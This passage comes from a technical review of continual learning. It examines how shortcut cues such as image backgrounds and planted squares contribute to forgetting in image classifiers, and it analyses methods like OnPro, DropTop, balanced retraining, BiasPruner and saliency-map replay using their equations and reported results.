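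One remedy is to add the pattern equally to images of all classes in the new data, so that it doesn't predict the label. When Salman and colleagues did this with the square, fine-tuning the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. Continual learners that freeze a pretrained network may therefore have trouble correcting its shortcuts, even when the patterns behind them don't predict the labels in later tasks.

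Natural biases transferred too. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences. Networks pretrained on it were still sensitive to yellow circles and chain patterns after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Salman and colleagues found that gender bias on CelebA survived fine-tuning of the whole network. One possible reason is that their new dataset for this test contained only women, so it could not correct what the network had learned about men, while Lee and colleagues' second task contained both sexes in balance. But this can't be the full explanation, because colour bias survived in Lee and colleagues' experiment on Split CIFAR-100S even though the second task there was also balanced.

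*Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* treats over-reliance on old shortcuts as a separate problem from forgetting, although its own experiment found no such over-reliance. The distinction is useful because, as Lesort points out, a network may have to forget temporarily, doing worse on past tasks, to replace a shortcut with a better feature.

### Other explanations of forgetting

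The main alternative explanation for forgetting is the output layer's bias toward recent classes, which would arise even if every photograph had the same grey background. Wasilewski and colleagues describe a debate about how much forgetting comes from the output layer and how much from changes in the features. Earlier studies mostly attributed it to the output layer, while more recent ones suggest that networks also forget features, in ways that are harder to detect.

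This explanation is compatible with the shortcut explanation. Training on birds also lowers the weights that connect sky features to the airplane class, so a shared background can determine which old classes are most harmed by the bias toward new ones.

Another possibility is that online learners never learn good features. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) replaced the trained network with a fixed random function of the pixels. The method keeps a running average of the resulting features for each class and assigns a new image to the nearest average, after correcting for correlations between features. Without storing any images, it reached 55.6% accuracy on Split CIFAR-10, while ER reached 19.4% and OnPro 57.8% with 100 stored images each. On Split CIFAR-100, it reached 28.6%, compared with 22.7% for OnPro with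 500 stored images. With 1,000 stored images, OnPro did slightly better, at 30.0% in Wei and colleagues' results.

ER's features may therefore be so poor that it matters little whether they respond to objects or backgrounds. But Prabhu and colleagues changed the classifier as well as the features. Class averages don't favour recent classes the way a trained output layer does, so some of the advantage over ER could come from the classifier.

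Their result also bears on backgrounds. The random function approximates a measure of similarity between two images $x$ and $x'$ that depends on the total difference between their pixels:

$$K(x,x') = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the difference grows. A sky that fills most of the image accounts for much of this difference, so the method probably relies heavily on backgrounds. It still beats ER by 36 percentage points, which suggests that using the background alone does not explain ER's low accuracy.

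The network may also retain the knowledge but fail to use it. Language model researchers call this spurious forgetting because the forgetting is only apparent. The term is unrelated to spurious features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. In one setting, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though it never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined.

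They trace the collapse to a shift that moves the representations of all old facts in the same direction. In a simplified model, the representation $h_a$ of an old fact initially changes at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much structure the facts' inputs share and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Because the old facts move together, they stay distinguishable from one another, but the output layer misreads them. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse in a model trained on the invented biographies.

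In an image classifier, a background common to airplanes and birds might act as the shared structure, so that learning birds moves the representations of airplanes. Sharing a cue could then make forgetting worse without erasing what the network knows about airplanes. This is only an analogy, because Palit and colleagues did not study images.

### Varying the cues and keeping the objects

To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the objects the same and vary how much the backgrounds of different tasks overlap. They could then freeze the network and retrain its last layer on images of all classes. The explanations lead to different expectations:

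| Explanation | Forgetting when tasks share backgrounds | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Background cues | Rises | Recovers if the network also has good object features |
| Preference for recent classes | Changes little | Recovers |
| Poorly trained features | Changes little | Stays low |
| Hidden knowledge | May rise | Recovers |

Lesort varied the cue while keeping the same photographs. Each of his ten tasks used CIFAR-10 images divided into two groups, with vehicles and horses in one and the remaining animals in the other. A small coloured square predicted the group, but its colours changed with each task. When every training image had a square, the methods he tested averaged below 70% accuracy on images without squares, compared with 96.7% for a network trained without squares. Networks sometimes found a good solution during the sequence and then lost it. Lesort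 did not compare cues that reappear in later tasks with cues that don't.

*Where is the Truth?* makes this comparison with computer-generated scenes. The network has to decide whether a scene contains both a sphere and a small cube, and this rule is the same in all three tasks. Each task also has a shortcut. In the first task, every positive scene contains a blue object and no negative scene does. Metal objects play this role in the second task and large objects in the third. In one version of the dataset, each cue appears only in its own task. In the other, cues from one task can also appear in the positive and negative scenes of other tasks. These are the results for a ResNet-18, where guessing would score 50%:

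| | Cues appear only in their own task | Cues can appear in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 after task 3, no replay (%) | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Task 1 after task 3, ER with 100 stored images (%) | 100.0 | 54.6 |
| Scenes without planted cues, ER (%) | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| Scenes without planted cues, all tasks trained together (%) | 50.0 | 95.7 |

A network that learned the true rule in the first task would have nothing to forget, because the same rule solves the other two. The drop in accuracy on the first task is therefore good evidence that shortcuts can cause forgetting. With ER, the drop also depends on whether tasks share cues, as Kim and colleagues' argument requires. When tasks don't share cues, ER keeps its accuracy on the first task by learning something like "blue, metal or large", which works for all the tasks. That rule fails when cues are shared.

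Without replay, however, the network forgets the first task completely in both versions. It probably switches to looking for large objects, which the first task's scenes don't contain in the version without shared cues. A shortcut can therefore cause forgetting even if the tasks share no cue. With ER, the network scores perfectly in that version but still does no better than chance on scenes without planted cues, so preventing forgetting doesn't remove shortcuts.

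The experiment has the same two answers in every task, so no new classes compete with old ones, and its cues are properties of objects, not backgrounds. Researchers could come closer to Wei and colleagues' case by using the cut-out objects in ImageNet-9. After a network has learned dogs and birds, they could teach it vehicles and reptiles, with the same objects pasted either onto the backgrounds of the first task or onto entirely different ones. Shared backgrounds would make the classes harder to tell apart even for a network trained on all of them at once, so researchers would need to subtract that effect. If shared backgrounds lowered final accuracy on dogs and birds by 20 points in sequential training and by 5 points in joint training, about 15 points of the drop would be due to learning in sequence.

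## Training changes aimed at features: prototypes, dropped activations and balanced retraining

If reliance on background cues causes part of a network's forgetting, a training method that reduces this reliance should also reduce forgetting. Several groups have designed methods for this purpose, and most report higher accuracy. But accuracy can also rise for other reasons, such as more varied training images or a weaker preference for new classes, so testing whether reliance fell requires a separate measure, such as BMR or the background gap on ImageNet-9.

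### Prototypes from a single batch

Wei and colleagues designed OnPro to make a network learn what is typical of each class. At every step, the network receives ten new images and 64 stored ones, along with altered copies that OnPro has cropped, flipped, rotated or turned grey. A small extra layer, the projection head, converts each image's feature vector into a list of 128 numbers with a total length of one. The online prototype of class $i$ is the average of these lists $z_j$ over the $n_i$ images of that class in the batch:

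$$p_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j:\,y_j=i} z_j$$

Some earlier methods compute a class's prototype by averaging over all its stored images or by keeping a running average. Wei and colleagues argue that such averages can preserve old features that no longer separate the classes, so they recompute every prototype from the current batch.

OnPro rescales the prototypes to length one and compares them with $\hat p_i$, the prototypes of the altered copies. For $K$ classes in the batch and a constant $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is

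$$\ell = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(p_i\cdot\hat p_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(p_i\cdot\hat p_j/\tau) + \sum_{j\neq i}\exp(p_i\cdot p_j/\tau)}$$

The product of two prototypes is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Lowering the loss pulls the two versions of a class together and pushes different classes apart. OnPro adds the loss for the new images to the loss for the stored images. The stored images soon include the new classes too, because the buffer takes in images at every step.

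Wei and colleagues argue that prototypes avoid information unrelated to the class. Averaging removes details peculiar to one photograph, such as a cloud in the corner, but it keeps whatever most photographs of a class share, and most airplane photographs have sky. The grey copies may discourage the network from relying on the colour blue, but the sky in them is still smooth and still behind the airplane.

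The prototype loss penalizes reliance on a background cue only once another class shares that background. Suppose the network represents each image by a single number, +1 for a blue background and −1 for a green one. In the first task, airplanes have a prototype of +1 and cats of −1, and the loss is 0.04, the lowest it can be with two classes. If birds and deer then arrive with prototypes of +1 and −1, the loss over stored images of all four classes is 1.12. To lower it, the network has to use something other than the background to separate airplanes from birds. Lesort pointed out that ordinary replay has the same effect.

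### Mixing the classes most easily confused

OnPro's other component concentrates on pairs of classes whose prototypes lie close together. It gives each pair of classes in the buffer a probability that falls with the distance between their prototypes:

$$P_{i,j} \propto \exp\big(-\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, OnPro uses these probabilities to choose 16 of the 64 stored images for the next step and picks the other 48 at random. It then applies mixup, which blends pairs of images and normally blends their labels in the same proportion.

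This component might reduce reliance on shared backgrounds more than the prototype loss does. If airplanes and birds have similar prototypes because of the sky, OnPro will often blend images of the two. When both images have sky in the background, the sky gives no clue to how much of each is in the blend. Wei and colleagues present the mixing as a way to sharpen the boundaries between classes and don't make this argument.

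With 100 stored images on Split CIFAR-10, OnPro reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for OCM, the next best method. With 500 stored images the lead shrank to 2.5 points. Removing parts of OnPro had these effects with 100 stored images:

| | Average accuracy (%) | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OnPro | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| Without the prototype loss | 53.1 | 24.7 |
| Without the mixup feedback | 52.0 | 34.6 |
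| Without either | 46.4 | 36.0 |
| With new images added to the classification loss | 48.5 | 46.6 |

The prototype loss, which Wei and colleagues introduced to resist shortcuts, added 4.7 points of accuracy but reduced forgetting by only 1.5 points, compared with 11.4 points for the mixup feedback. Mixing images completely at random gave an accuracy of 53.5%, lower than choosing them by class similarity. On CIFAR-100, the prototype loss added 3.4 points of accuracy and the feedback added 1.2.

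OnPro trains its output layer only on images from the buffer, a less prominent design choice whose effect appears in the last row of the table. When Wei and colleagues also included the incoming images, accuracy fell by 9.3 points and forgetting doubled. They explain that the new classes then outnumber the old ones, so the output layer overfits to the new classes. A good part of OnPro's success therefore comes from limiting bias toward recent classes.

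The evidence that OnPro reduces reliance on backgrounds is its Grad-CAM++ maps, since neither the paper nor its supplement includes a test with changed backgrounds. The supplement also includes an indirect argument about shortcuts. Wei and colleagues argue that distillation passes them on by penalising a network for departing from the features or scores of an earlier copy of itself. When they added distillation to ER with 500 stored images, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 17.6%. However, distilling from a copy with poorly trained object features could also lower accuracy. DER++, which also penalises a network for departing from its earlier scores, reached 50.9% in the same setting.

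Wei and colleagues also trained OnPro on 100 ImageNet classes, where they could have tested it with cut-out objects like those in ImageNet-9. But its accuracy there was 18.6%, compared with 9.6% for ER, so the test would have had few correct answers to examine. A test on Split CIFAR-10 would be more informative, even though that dataset has no object outlines.

### Blanking the most active cells

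DropTop, a method by Kim and colleagues, acts directly on the features by removing the most active cells during training. They assume that shortcut features are more active than other features, so this should remove mainly shortcuts and force the network to learn something else.

DropTop enlarges the feature maps of the last layer to the size of those of the first layer and multiplies the two. The last layer responds to meaningful parts of the image, while the first preserves fine outlines. Averaging the product over all channels gives a single map, $A$. DropTop then makes a mask with a zero for each of the $\kappa\%$ most active cells and a one for every other cell:

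$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if cell } (i,j) \text{ is among the top } \kappa\% \text{ of } A\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

DropTop multiplies the first layer's feature maps by this mask, so the blanked cells are missing from all later layers too. For the networks without pretraining, it always blanks 5% of the cells. If $\kappa$ is below 5%, it chooses the remaining cells at random. It blanks nothing during testing.

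DropTop is an odd remedy for backgrounds because it blanks so few cells. If the first feature map has 32 by 32 cells, DropTop blanks 51 of them, or about 5%. The sky usually fills much more of an airplane photograph than that, so most of it would remain even if every blanked cell lay in the sky. Blanking seems better suited to small cues, such as a fish's eye. Kim and colleagues tried higher rates, but performance began to drop above 7.5%.

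### A drop rate set by the training loss

DropTop adjusts $\kappa$ separately for each class. It alternates between a lower rate, $0.9\kappa$, and a higher one, $\kappa/0.9$, every three training steps. After each period it records how much the loss on stored images of that class has fallen. Once it has ten values for each rate, it adopts the rate that lowered the loss more if a t-test finds the difference significant.

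The procedure is fairly slow and noisy. Each decision takes 60 steps, and a task of 10,000 images in batches of 32 lasts 312 steps, so there is time for about five. With the thresholds Kim and colleagues chose, about one test in ten would change the rate even if both rates worked equally well. For ER the rate starts at 5%, its upper limit, so the first change can only lower it.

A more basic problem is that the loss on stored training images may not favour dropping a shortcut. Kim and colleagues reason that training lowers the loss more when more of the dropped features are shortcuts. During the first task, the opposite seems more likely. The stored and new airplanes both have sky behind them, so a network that can use the sky will classify the stored ones correctly sooner. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* notes that a spurious cue can speed up learning by supplying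 an easy signal. The rule would then lower the drop rate and keep more of the sky features.

The rule makes more sense after birds are introduced. The buffer then contains both airplanes and birds, the sky no longer separates them, and blanking part of it may help the network find the wings and beaks. The rule could therefore respond to cues that no longer distinguish the classes seen so far. It cannot detect a cue that still predicts the labels of all stored images but would fail for an airplane on a runway.

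Kim and colleagues checked one part of the procedure by training a separate network for each of the two rates instead of alternating between them in a single network. The two versions made the same adjustment 82% of the time. This supports the alternation but not the assumption that a faster fall in the loss means fewer shortcuts.

They also compared DropTop with simpler ways of blanking cells. The figures are averages over five replay methods and two altered versions of the Split ImageNet-9 test images. One version shows only the object on a black background, and the other uses style transfer to change the local texture. The figure without blanking is derived from their separate results.

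| Cells blanked | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random cells | 33.6 |
| Most active in the last layer | 33.7 |
| Most active in the combined map, fixed rate | 35.8 |
| DropTop | 36.4 |

Choosing cells from the combined map clearly helped, but adjusting the rate added only 0.6 points on average. Two of the five methods, DER++ and MIR, did better with a fixed rate.

### Accuracy on objects without backgrounds

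To check directly whether the networks relied on backgrounds, Kim and colleagues trained each one on ordinary Split ImageNet-9 photographs, then tested it on both ordinary photographs and the version with only the object. They averaged the accuracy measured after each of the four tasks, so their figures are higher than accuracy at the end of training.

Among the replay methods, MIR replays the images that the next update would harm most, GSS stores images with varied gradients, and ASER chooses images that help preserve the boundaries between classes. L2P and DualPrompt adapt a pretrained vision transformer by learning prompts, which are short sequences of extra inputs, and Kim and colleagues gave both a small buffer. Each arrow in the table leads from the result without DropTop to the result with it. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The gap is the difference between accuracy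 on the original photographs and accuracy on objects alone, and the share kept is the second as a percentage of the first.

| | Original (%) | Object only (%) | Gap (points) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 46.1 → 48.9 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 13.3 → 13.0 | 71.1 → 73.4 |
| DER++ | 44.2 → 45.4 | 33.2 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 10.9 | 75.1 → 76.0 |
| MIR | 39.3 → 42.0 | 32.1 → 35.4 | 7.2 → 6.6 | 81.7 → 84.3 |
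| GSS | 40.3 → 41.3 | 34.5 → 36.5 | 5.8 → 4.8 | 85.6 → 88.4 |
| ASER | 39.7 → 41.6 | 30.2 → 31.2 | 9.5 → 10.4 | 76.1 → 75.0 |
| L2P | 95.3 → 97.1 | 91.0 → 92.9 | 4.3 → 4.2 | 95.5 → 95.7 |
| DualPrompt | 96.1 → 97.5 | 90.8 → 93.5 | 5.3 → 4.0 | 94.5 → 95.9 |

DropTop improved accuracy on objects alone for every method, but accuracy on the original photographs rose by nearly as much. For the five methods without pretraining, the average gap between the two went from 9.4 to 9.1 points. ER's gap narrowed by 0.3 points, well within the error of about one point implied by its standard errors, assuming they are independent. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the relative improvement was greater without backgrounds, at 6.6% on average, but the same number of points is a larger percentage of a lower starting value. In points, the average gain was 2.1 on objects alone and 1.9 on the original photographs.

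The results favour DropTop more when measured by the share of accuracy kept, which rose for four of the five replay methods and from 77.9% to 79.4% on average over all five. The gain is larger when only accuracy above chance is counted. Chance is 50% after the first task and 12.5% after the last, and averages 26% over the four tasks. ER kept 34% of its above-chance accuracy without DropTop and 43% with it, and the average for the five methods rose from 42% to 49%. DropTop may therefore have reduced reliance on backgrounds somewhat, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

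The gains on objects alone may also have another explanation. DropTop trains a network on feature maps with missing pieces, and an image of an object on a black background is also missing a piece, so the network may have become better at handling such images. For ER, blanking random cells raised the average over the two altered test sets from 36.1% to 38.1%, while DropTop raised it to about 39%. Random blanking lowered the average for the other four methods, so this explanation probably doesn't fully account for the gains. Testing on the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of ImageNet-9 would largely avoid the problem, because both have a complete background.

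With DropTop, ER's average forgetting fell from 55.8 to 44.0 points on the original photographs but rose from 45.0 to 47.8 on objects alone. If ER had forgotten less because it relied more on objects, we would expect forgetting to fall on both. It did fall on both for the other four replay methods, by varying amounts.

The pretrained transformers had much less room to improve in accuracy, but DropTop greatly reduced their forgetting. DualPrompt's forgetting fell from 9.9 to 3.7 points on the original photographs and from 20.0 to 9.8 on objects alone. DualPrompt's gap also narrowed the most, by 1.3 points, though given the large standard errors this could be chance. L2P's gap hardly changed, even though its forgetting on the original photographs fell by more than half.

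### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

Another approach leaves the features alone and changes how the network uses them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes training a network as usual, then retraining only its last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the label. If the network has learned features for both wings and sky, retraining can increase the weight on the wings and reduce the weight on the sky.

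Lee and colleagues adapted this idea to continual learning in group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS). A group here means the images that share a value of the cue, such as colour or grey. While the network learns the tasks with any existing method, BGS fills a buffer with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and group. For a buffer of $K$ images, $C$ classes and $G$ groups, it aims for

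$$k = \frac{K}{C \times G}$$

images per combination. With 1,000 images, 100 classes and two groups, that means five colour and five grey images of each class. After the last task, BGS retrains the last layer on this buffer.

Lee and colleagues tested BGS on ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100S, where colour partly predicts the class. They published the results twice, first in 2023 and then in a revised conference paper, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. With ER and 1,000 stored images, the results were:

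| | Accuracy (%) | BMR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ER, 2023 | 54.8 | 29.2 |
| ER with BGS, 2023 | 59.4 | 20.9 |
| ER, 2024 | 61.3 | 29.2 |
| ER with BGS, 2024 | 60.8 | 21.8 |

In both versions, BGS lowered BMR, the share of correct answers that changed with the colour, by seven or eight percentage points. It also raised accuracy in the 2023 version, but not in the 2024 version, where ER alone did better than before. The later result strengthens the evidence that BGS reduces reliance on colour, because higher accuracy could partly explain the lower BMR in 2023 but not in 2024.

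The evidence on this question is better for BGS than for OnPro or DropTop because Lee and colleagues changed the cue in each test image and counted the answers that changed. BGS also reduced BMR when they combined it with other continual learning methods, including in class-incremental tests where the cue was visual noise in the training images of one class per task. In those tests, adding BGS to ER lowered BMR from 36.5% to 26.2% with 1,000 stored images and raised accuracy from 23.5% to 26.3%. But the main comparison doesn't include retraining the last layer on a buffer balanced only by class, which would show how much of the improvement came from balancing the cue and how much from correcting the preference for recent classes.

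### What the last layer cannot remove

A BMR of 21.8% is still high, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the features may remain biased after BGS. A feature that responds to both wings and sky contributes to the airplane score when either is present, and no last-layer weight can separate the two. The last layer also cannot create a wing feature that the network never learned.

Their own measurements suggest that the bias does reach the features. They scored how similar the network's features were for colour and grey images from the second of two tasks. The similarity fell when the first task had a stronger colour bias and when EWC more strongly protected what the network had learned there. Likewise, Salman and colleagues could not remove a planted bias by retraining only the last layer, even on balanced data.

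The class-incremental experiment also suggests that retraining the features lowers BMR more than retraining only the last layer. Lee and colleagues retrained the whole network on the balanced buffer for iCaRL, a replay method that assigns each image to the nearest class average, because iCaRL depends directly on the features. BMR fell from 38.3% to 14.8% with 1,000 stored images, compared with a fall of about ten points for ER, where only the last layer was retrained. The two methods also classify images differently, so the difference may not come from the retraining alone.

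The results were less consistent on photographs of faces. Lee and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair and measured DCA, here the difference in accuracy between women and men. With EWC and 160 stored images, BGS reduced DCA from 28.4 to 16.0 points but also lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 88.5%. With ER, BGS reduced DCA only from 27.1 to 26.4 points.

BGS also needs a group label for every image it considers storing. For backgrounds, someone would have to mark which photographs show sky, and the stream would have to include some airplanes without sky. The 2023 paper left out the watermark experiment because the training images had no watermark labels. Pasting cut-out objects onto new backgrounds could supply the missing combinations, but only for cues researchers already suspect.

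### Balance within each task

Lee and colleagues tested whether replay can solve the problem without group labels when the biases of different tasks cancel out. Their network sorted photographs of faces into young and not young. In the first task, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the others were men. The second task reversed this. ER could store as many images as it needed, and in the combined data gender did not predict youth.

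When the researchers divided the photographs between the two tasks at random, apart from this reversal, the opposite biases cancelled, with a DCA of 3.5 points on the first task and 3.2 on the second. But when everyone in one task had a closed mouth and everyone in the other had a slightly open one, DCA was 63.2 and 44.5 points. In the first task, the network recognised 96% of young women as young but only 31% of young men. In the second, it recognised 37% of young women and 88% of young men.

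The network had apparently learned to use the mouth to decide which link between gender and youth to apply. Something similar could happen with backgrounds. If one task had airplanes in the sky in bright photographs and another had airplanes on runways in dark ones, the network could learn a separate rule for each kind of photograph. A buffer with equal numbers of each kind might not stop it from relying on the sky in bright photographs. BGS is designed to avoid this by balancing the groups within every class of every task.

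### Pruning units that respond to easy images

Group labels are often unavailable or sensitive in medicine, where the cue may be a patient's skin tone, age or gender. Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024), in *BiasPruner*, try to remove the parts of a network that respond to such cues without using these labels. They begin by deliberately training a biased network with the loss

$$L_{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

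Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and $q$ is 0.7. The gradient of this loss equals that of the usual classification loss multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. An image with $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence on the weights, and one with $p_y = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. Training therefore gives relatively more weight to images the network already classifies well, which presumably contain the shortcut.

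BiasPruner then divides the training images of each class into easy ones, which the biased network classifies correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, and hard ones, which it misclassifies. For each unit, it measures how much the activation varies across the image. A unit's bias score for a class is the average of this variance over the easy images minus its average over the hard ones. BiasPruner averages the scores over the classes and removes the 60% of units with the highest scores. It then trains the remaining network for up to 20 more passes, with extra weight on hard images. Finally, it freezes this smaller network and uses the removed units to learn later tasks.

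The method assumes that easy images are easy because of a shortcut. An airplane photographed clearly from the side may also be easy, and a unit that responds strongly to its wings would then get a high bias score. An ablation suggests that the bias score contributes little in any case. These are results for three medical datasets, with accuracy first and then the demographic parity ratio, which is 1 when the network gives a diagnosis equally often to every group:

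| | Skin conditions, by skin tone | Skin lesions, by age | Chest X-rays, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasPruner | 51.2% / 0.331 | 85.8% / 0.642 | 50.7% / 0.821 |
| Random pruning | 50.8% / 0.328 | 84.2% / 0.637 | 49.8% / 0.814 |
| No extra weight on hard images | 48.1% / 0.247 | 79.2% / 0.576 | 46.8% / 0.754 |

Removing random units worked almost as well as removing those with high bias scores. Most of the benefit came from giving hard images extra weight, which would be easy to add to other methods. The extra weighting resembles balanced retraining, since hard images tend to be the ones that break the correlation. Bayasi and colleagues observed that the hard images were mostly from the minority group in examples from all three datasets.

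BiasPruner classified skin conditions much more accurately than PackNet, a comparable pruning method without protection against bias, which reached 41.4%. It was only slightly more accurate than the best competing method, which reweighted images using skin-tone labels and reached 50.8%. During testing, BiasPruner selects one of its smaller networks for each batch of images. This works only if all the images in a batch come from the same task, and that restriction makes it easier to choose among all classes.

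Bayasi and colleagues also looked for the cues in the features. They froze each network and trained a new classifier to predict skin tone, age or gender from its features. With ordinary training and with the deliberately biased network, this classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. With BiasPruner it scored between 0.49 and 0.67. This suggests that BiasPruner leaves less information about the cues in the features, which BGS does not attempt to do. The test does not measure reliance directly, because a network may represent skin tone without using it for the diagnosis. The researchers did not test backgrounds, although the same kind of classifier could be used to predict from a network's features whether an airplane photograph shows sky.

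### Newer methods against shortcuts

Later work also aims to remove shortcuts during sequential learning. In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) propose a method called Learning without Shortcuts. They say that biased data leads a network to rely on shortcuts both when it learns from the stream and when it retains old knowledge through its memory, which makes forgetting worse. This is a problem for replay because a buffer full of airplanes in the sky repeats the shortcut at every step. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) targets networks that grow as new classes arrive.

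Elisha and colleagues report that their 2026 method, C³L, is more accurate than both BGS and BiasPruner on the photographs of skin conditions and on ImageNet pictures with added noise. However, they infer from accuracy that C³L relies less on the cues, and they do not report BMR.

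## Training a model to keep or correct its saliency maps

Saliency maps can also be used in training. If a map is a differentiable function of the model's weights, researchers can add a loss term that depends on it, and training then adjusts the map as well as the answers. They may do this to correct a map that highlights the wrong region, or to keep a good map from changing during later tasks.

### A penalty on the wrong regions

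Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from a mask that marks what a network should ignore, with $A_d = 1$ for an irrelevant pixel $d$ and 0 for every other pixel. Their map is the gradient of the network's log probabilities with respect to each pixel $x_d$. They add the squared gradients in the marked region to the usual classification loss:

$$L = -\sum_k y_k\log\hat y_k + \lambda\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2$$

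Here $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues decided against the obvious alternative of rewarding large gradients on the relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because they should often be small when the input is far from the decision boundary.

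One test of the gradient penalty used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% when it was trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalising gradients on the squares brought accuracy back to 96%. This is strong evidence that the penalty works, because it comes from accuracy on images where the shortcut fails and doesn't rely on saliency maps.

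The strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose because researchers normally pick such settings by accuracy on validation images, which may contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large. With a much larger value, their network did no better than guessing.

The penalty also requires someone to know which region is wrong. When nobody does, they trained a network, penalised the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained again. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover the normal accuracy, though by the last repetition some networks had begun to use the squares again. The procedure produces several networks that use different features, and a person must still decide which to trust.

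### Replaying old maps

RRR, the method that Ebrahimi and colleagues developed for continual learning, needs no marked regions, because its targets are the Grad-CAM maps it stored after each task. The penalty on later changes is

$$L_{RRR} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat s)}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x)-\hat s\rVert_1\big]$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the current map of image $x$, $\hat s$ is the stored map, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all cells. A 7×7 map takes 196 bytes, about a thousandth of the memory needed for a 224×224-pixel colour photograph.

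Ebrahimi and colleagues report average gains of 2 to 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 3 to 6 on ImageNet-100, with 2,000 stored images. The results for ER are more uneven over time:

| Accuracy on all classes so far (%) | ER, after task 2 | ER + RRR, after task 2 | ER, after last task | ER + RRR, after last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 74.5 | 78.5 | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 83.1 | 85.1 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
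| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 95.2 | 96.5 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| CUB-200, 11 tasks | 49.7 | 53.5 | 19.8 | 23.6 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 shrank to one point by the end, which is within the variation between runs for the ten-task version. The gain on ImageNet-100 grew to five points. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet-100's larger images, which produce larger maps. This is plausible, since a CIFAR map has at most 16 cells and shows little about where the evidence lies.

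RRR may also work for a reason unrelated to which parts of the image the network uses. In a network with average pooling, the mean of the CAM map equals the class score apart from a constant, so penalising changes to the map also discourages changes to the score of the correct class. DER++ does much the same by storing the scores. However, iCaRL already penalises departures from its old outputs, and adding RRR still improved it by 4.6 points on ImageNet-100, so the maps probably add something. Comparing RRR with a network that stores an equally small amount of other information about each image would show how much.

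### When the stored map is wrong

RRR preserves a map whether it is good or bad. Suppose the network has learned to recognise airplanes by the sky, and the stored map of one photograph has a value of 0.8 on the sky and 0.2 on the wing. When the network later learns birds, replaying the photograph alongside them starts to teach it to use the wing, and the two values swap. The RRR penalty rises from zero to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the part of the loss meant to preserve old knowledge penalises the correction.

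Elisha and colleagues call this a self-referential drift loop. Lesort warned of the same problem in EWC, with weights instead of maps. "Loop" is a little strong for a single image, because its target map stays fixed once it is in the buffer. But a network that keeps using the sky will probably also produce maps that emphasize the sky for the birds it stores next, and these maps become targets too.

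The harm from training a model to keep its saliency maps depends on how many of the stored maps are wrong. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' pointing-game test, the brightest point of the map was on the bird in 80% of ER's correct answers just after each task, so most of the stored maps were probably reasonable. Elisha and colleagues argue from the structure of the loss and do not plant a known shortcut to test whether RRR preserves it.

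### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Elisha and colleagues' alternative, C³L, uses maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, describe a way to divide a class score among the pixels of an image. The relevance of the output is the score itself. Each neuron $k$ then passes its relevance $R_k$ back to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

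$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives, and the process continues down to the pixels. At every layer the relevances add up to the same total, which is the conservation rule:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pixels}} R_i = \dots = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{last layer}} R_k = s_c$$

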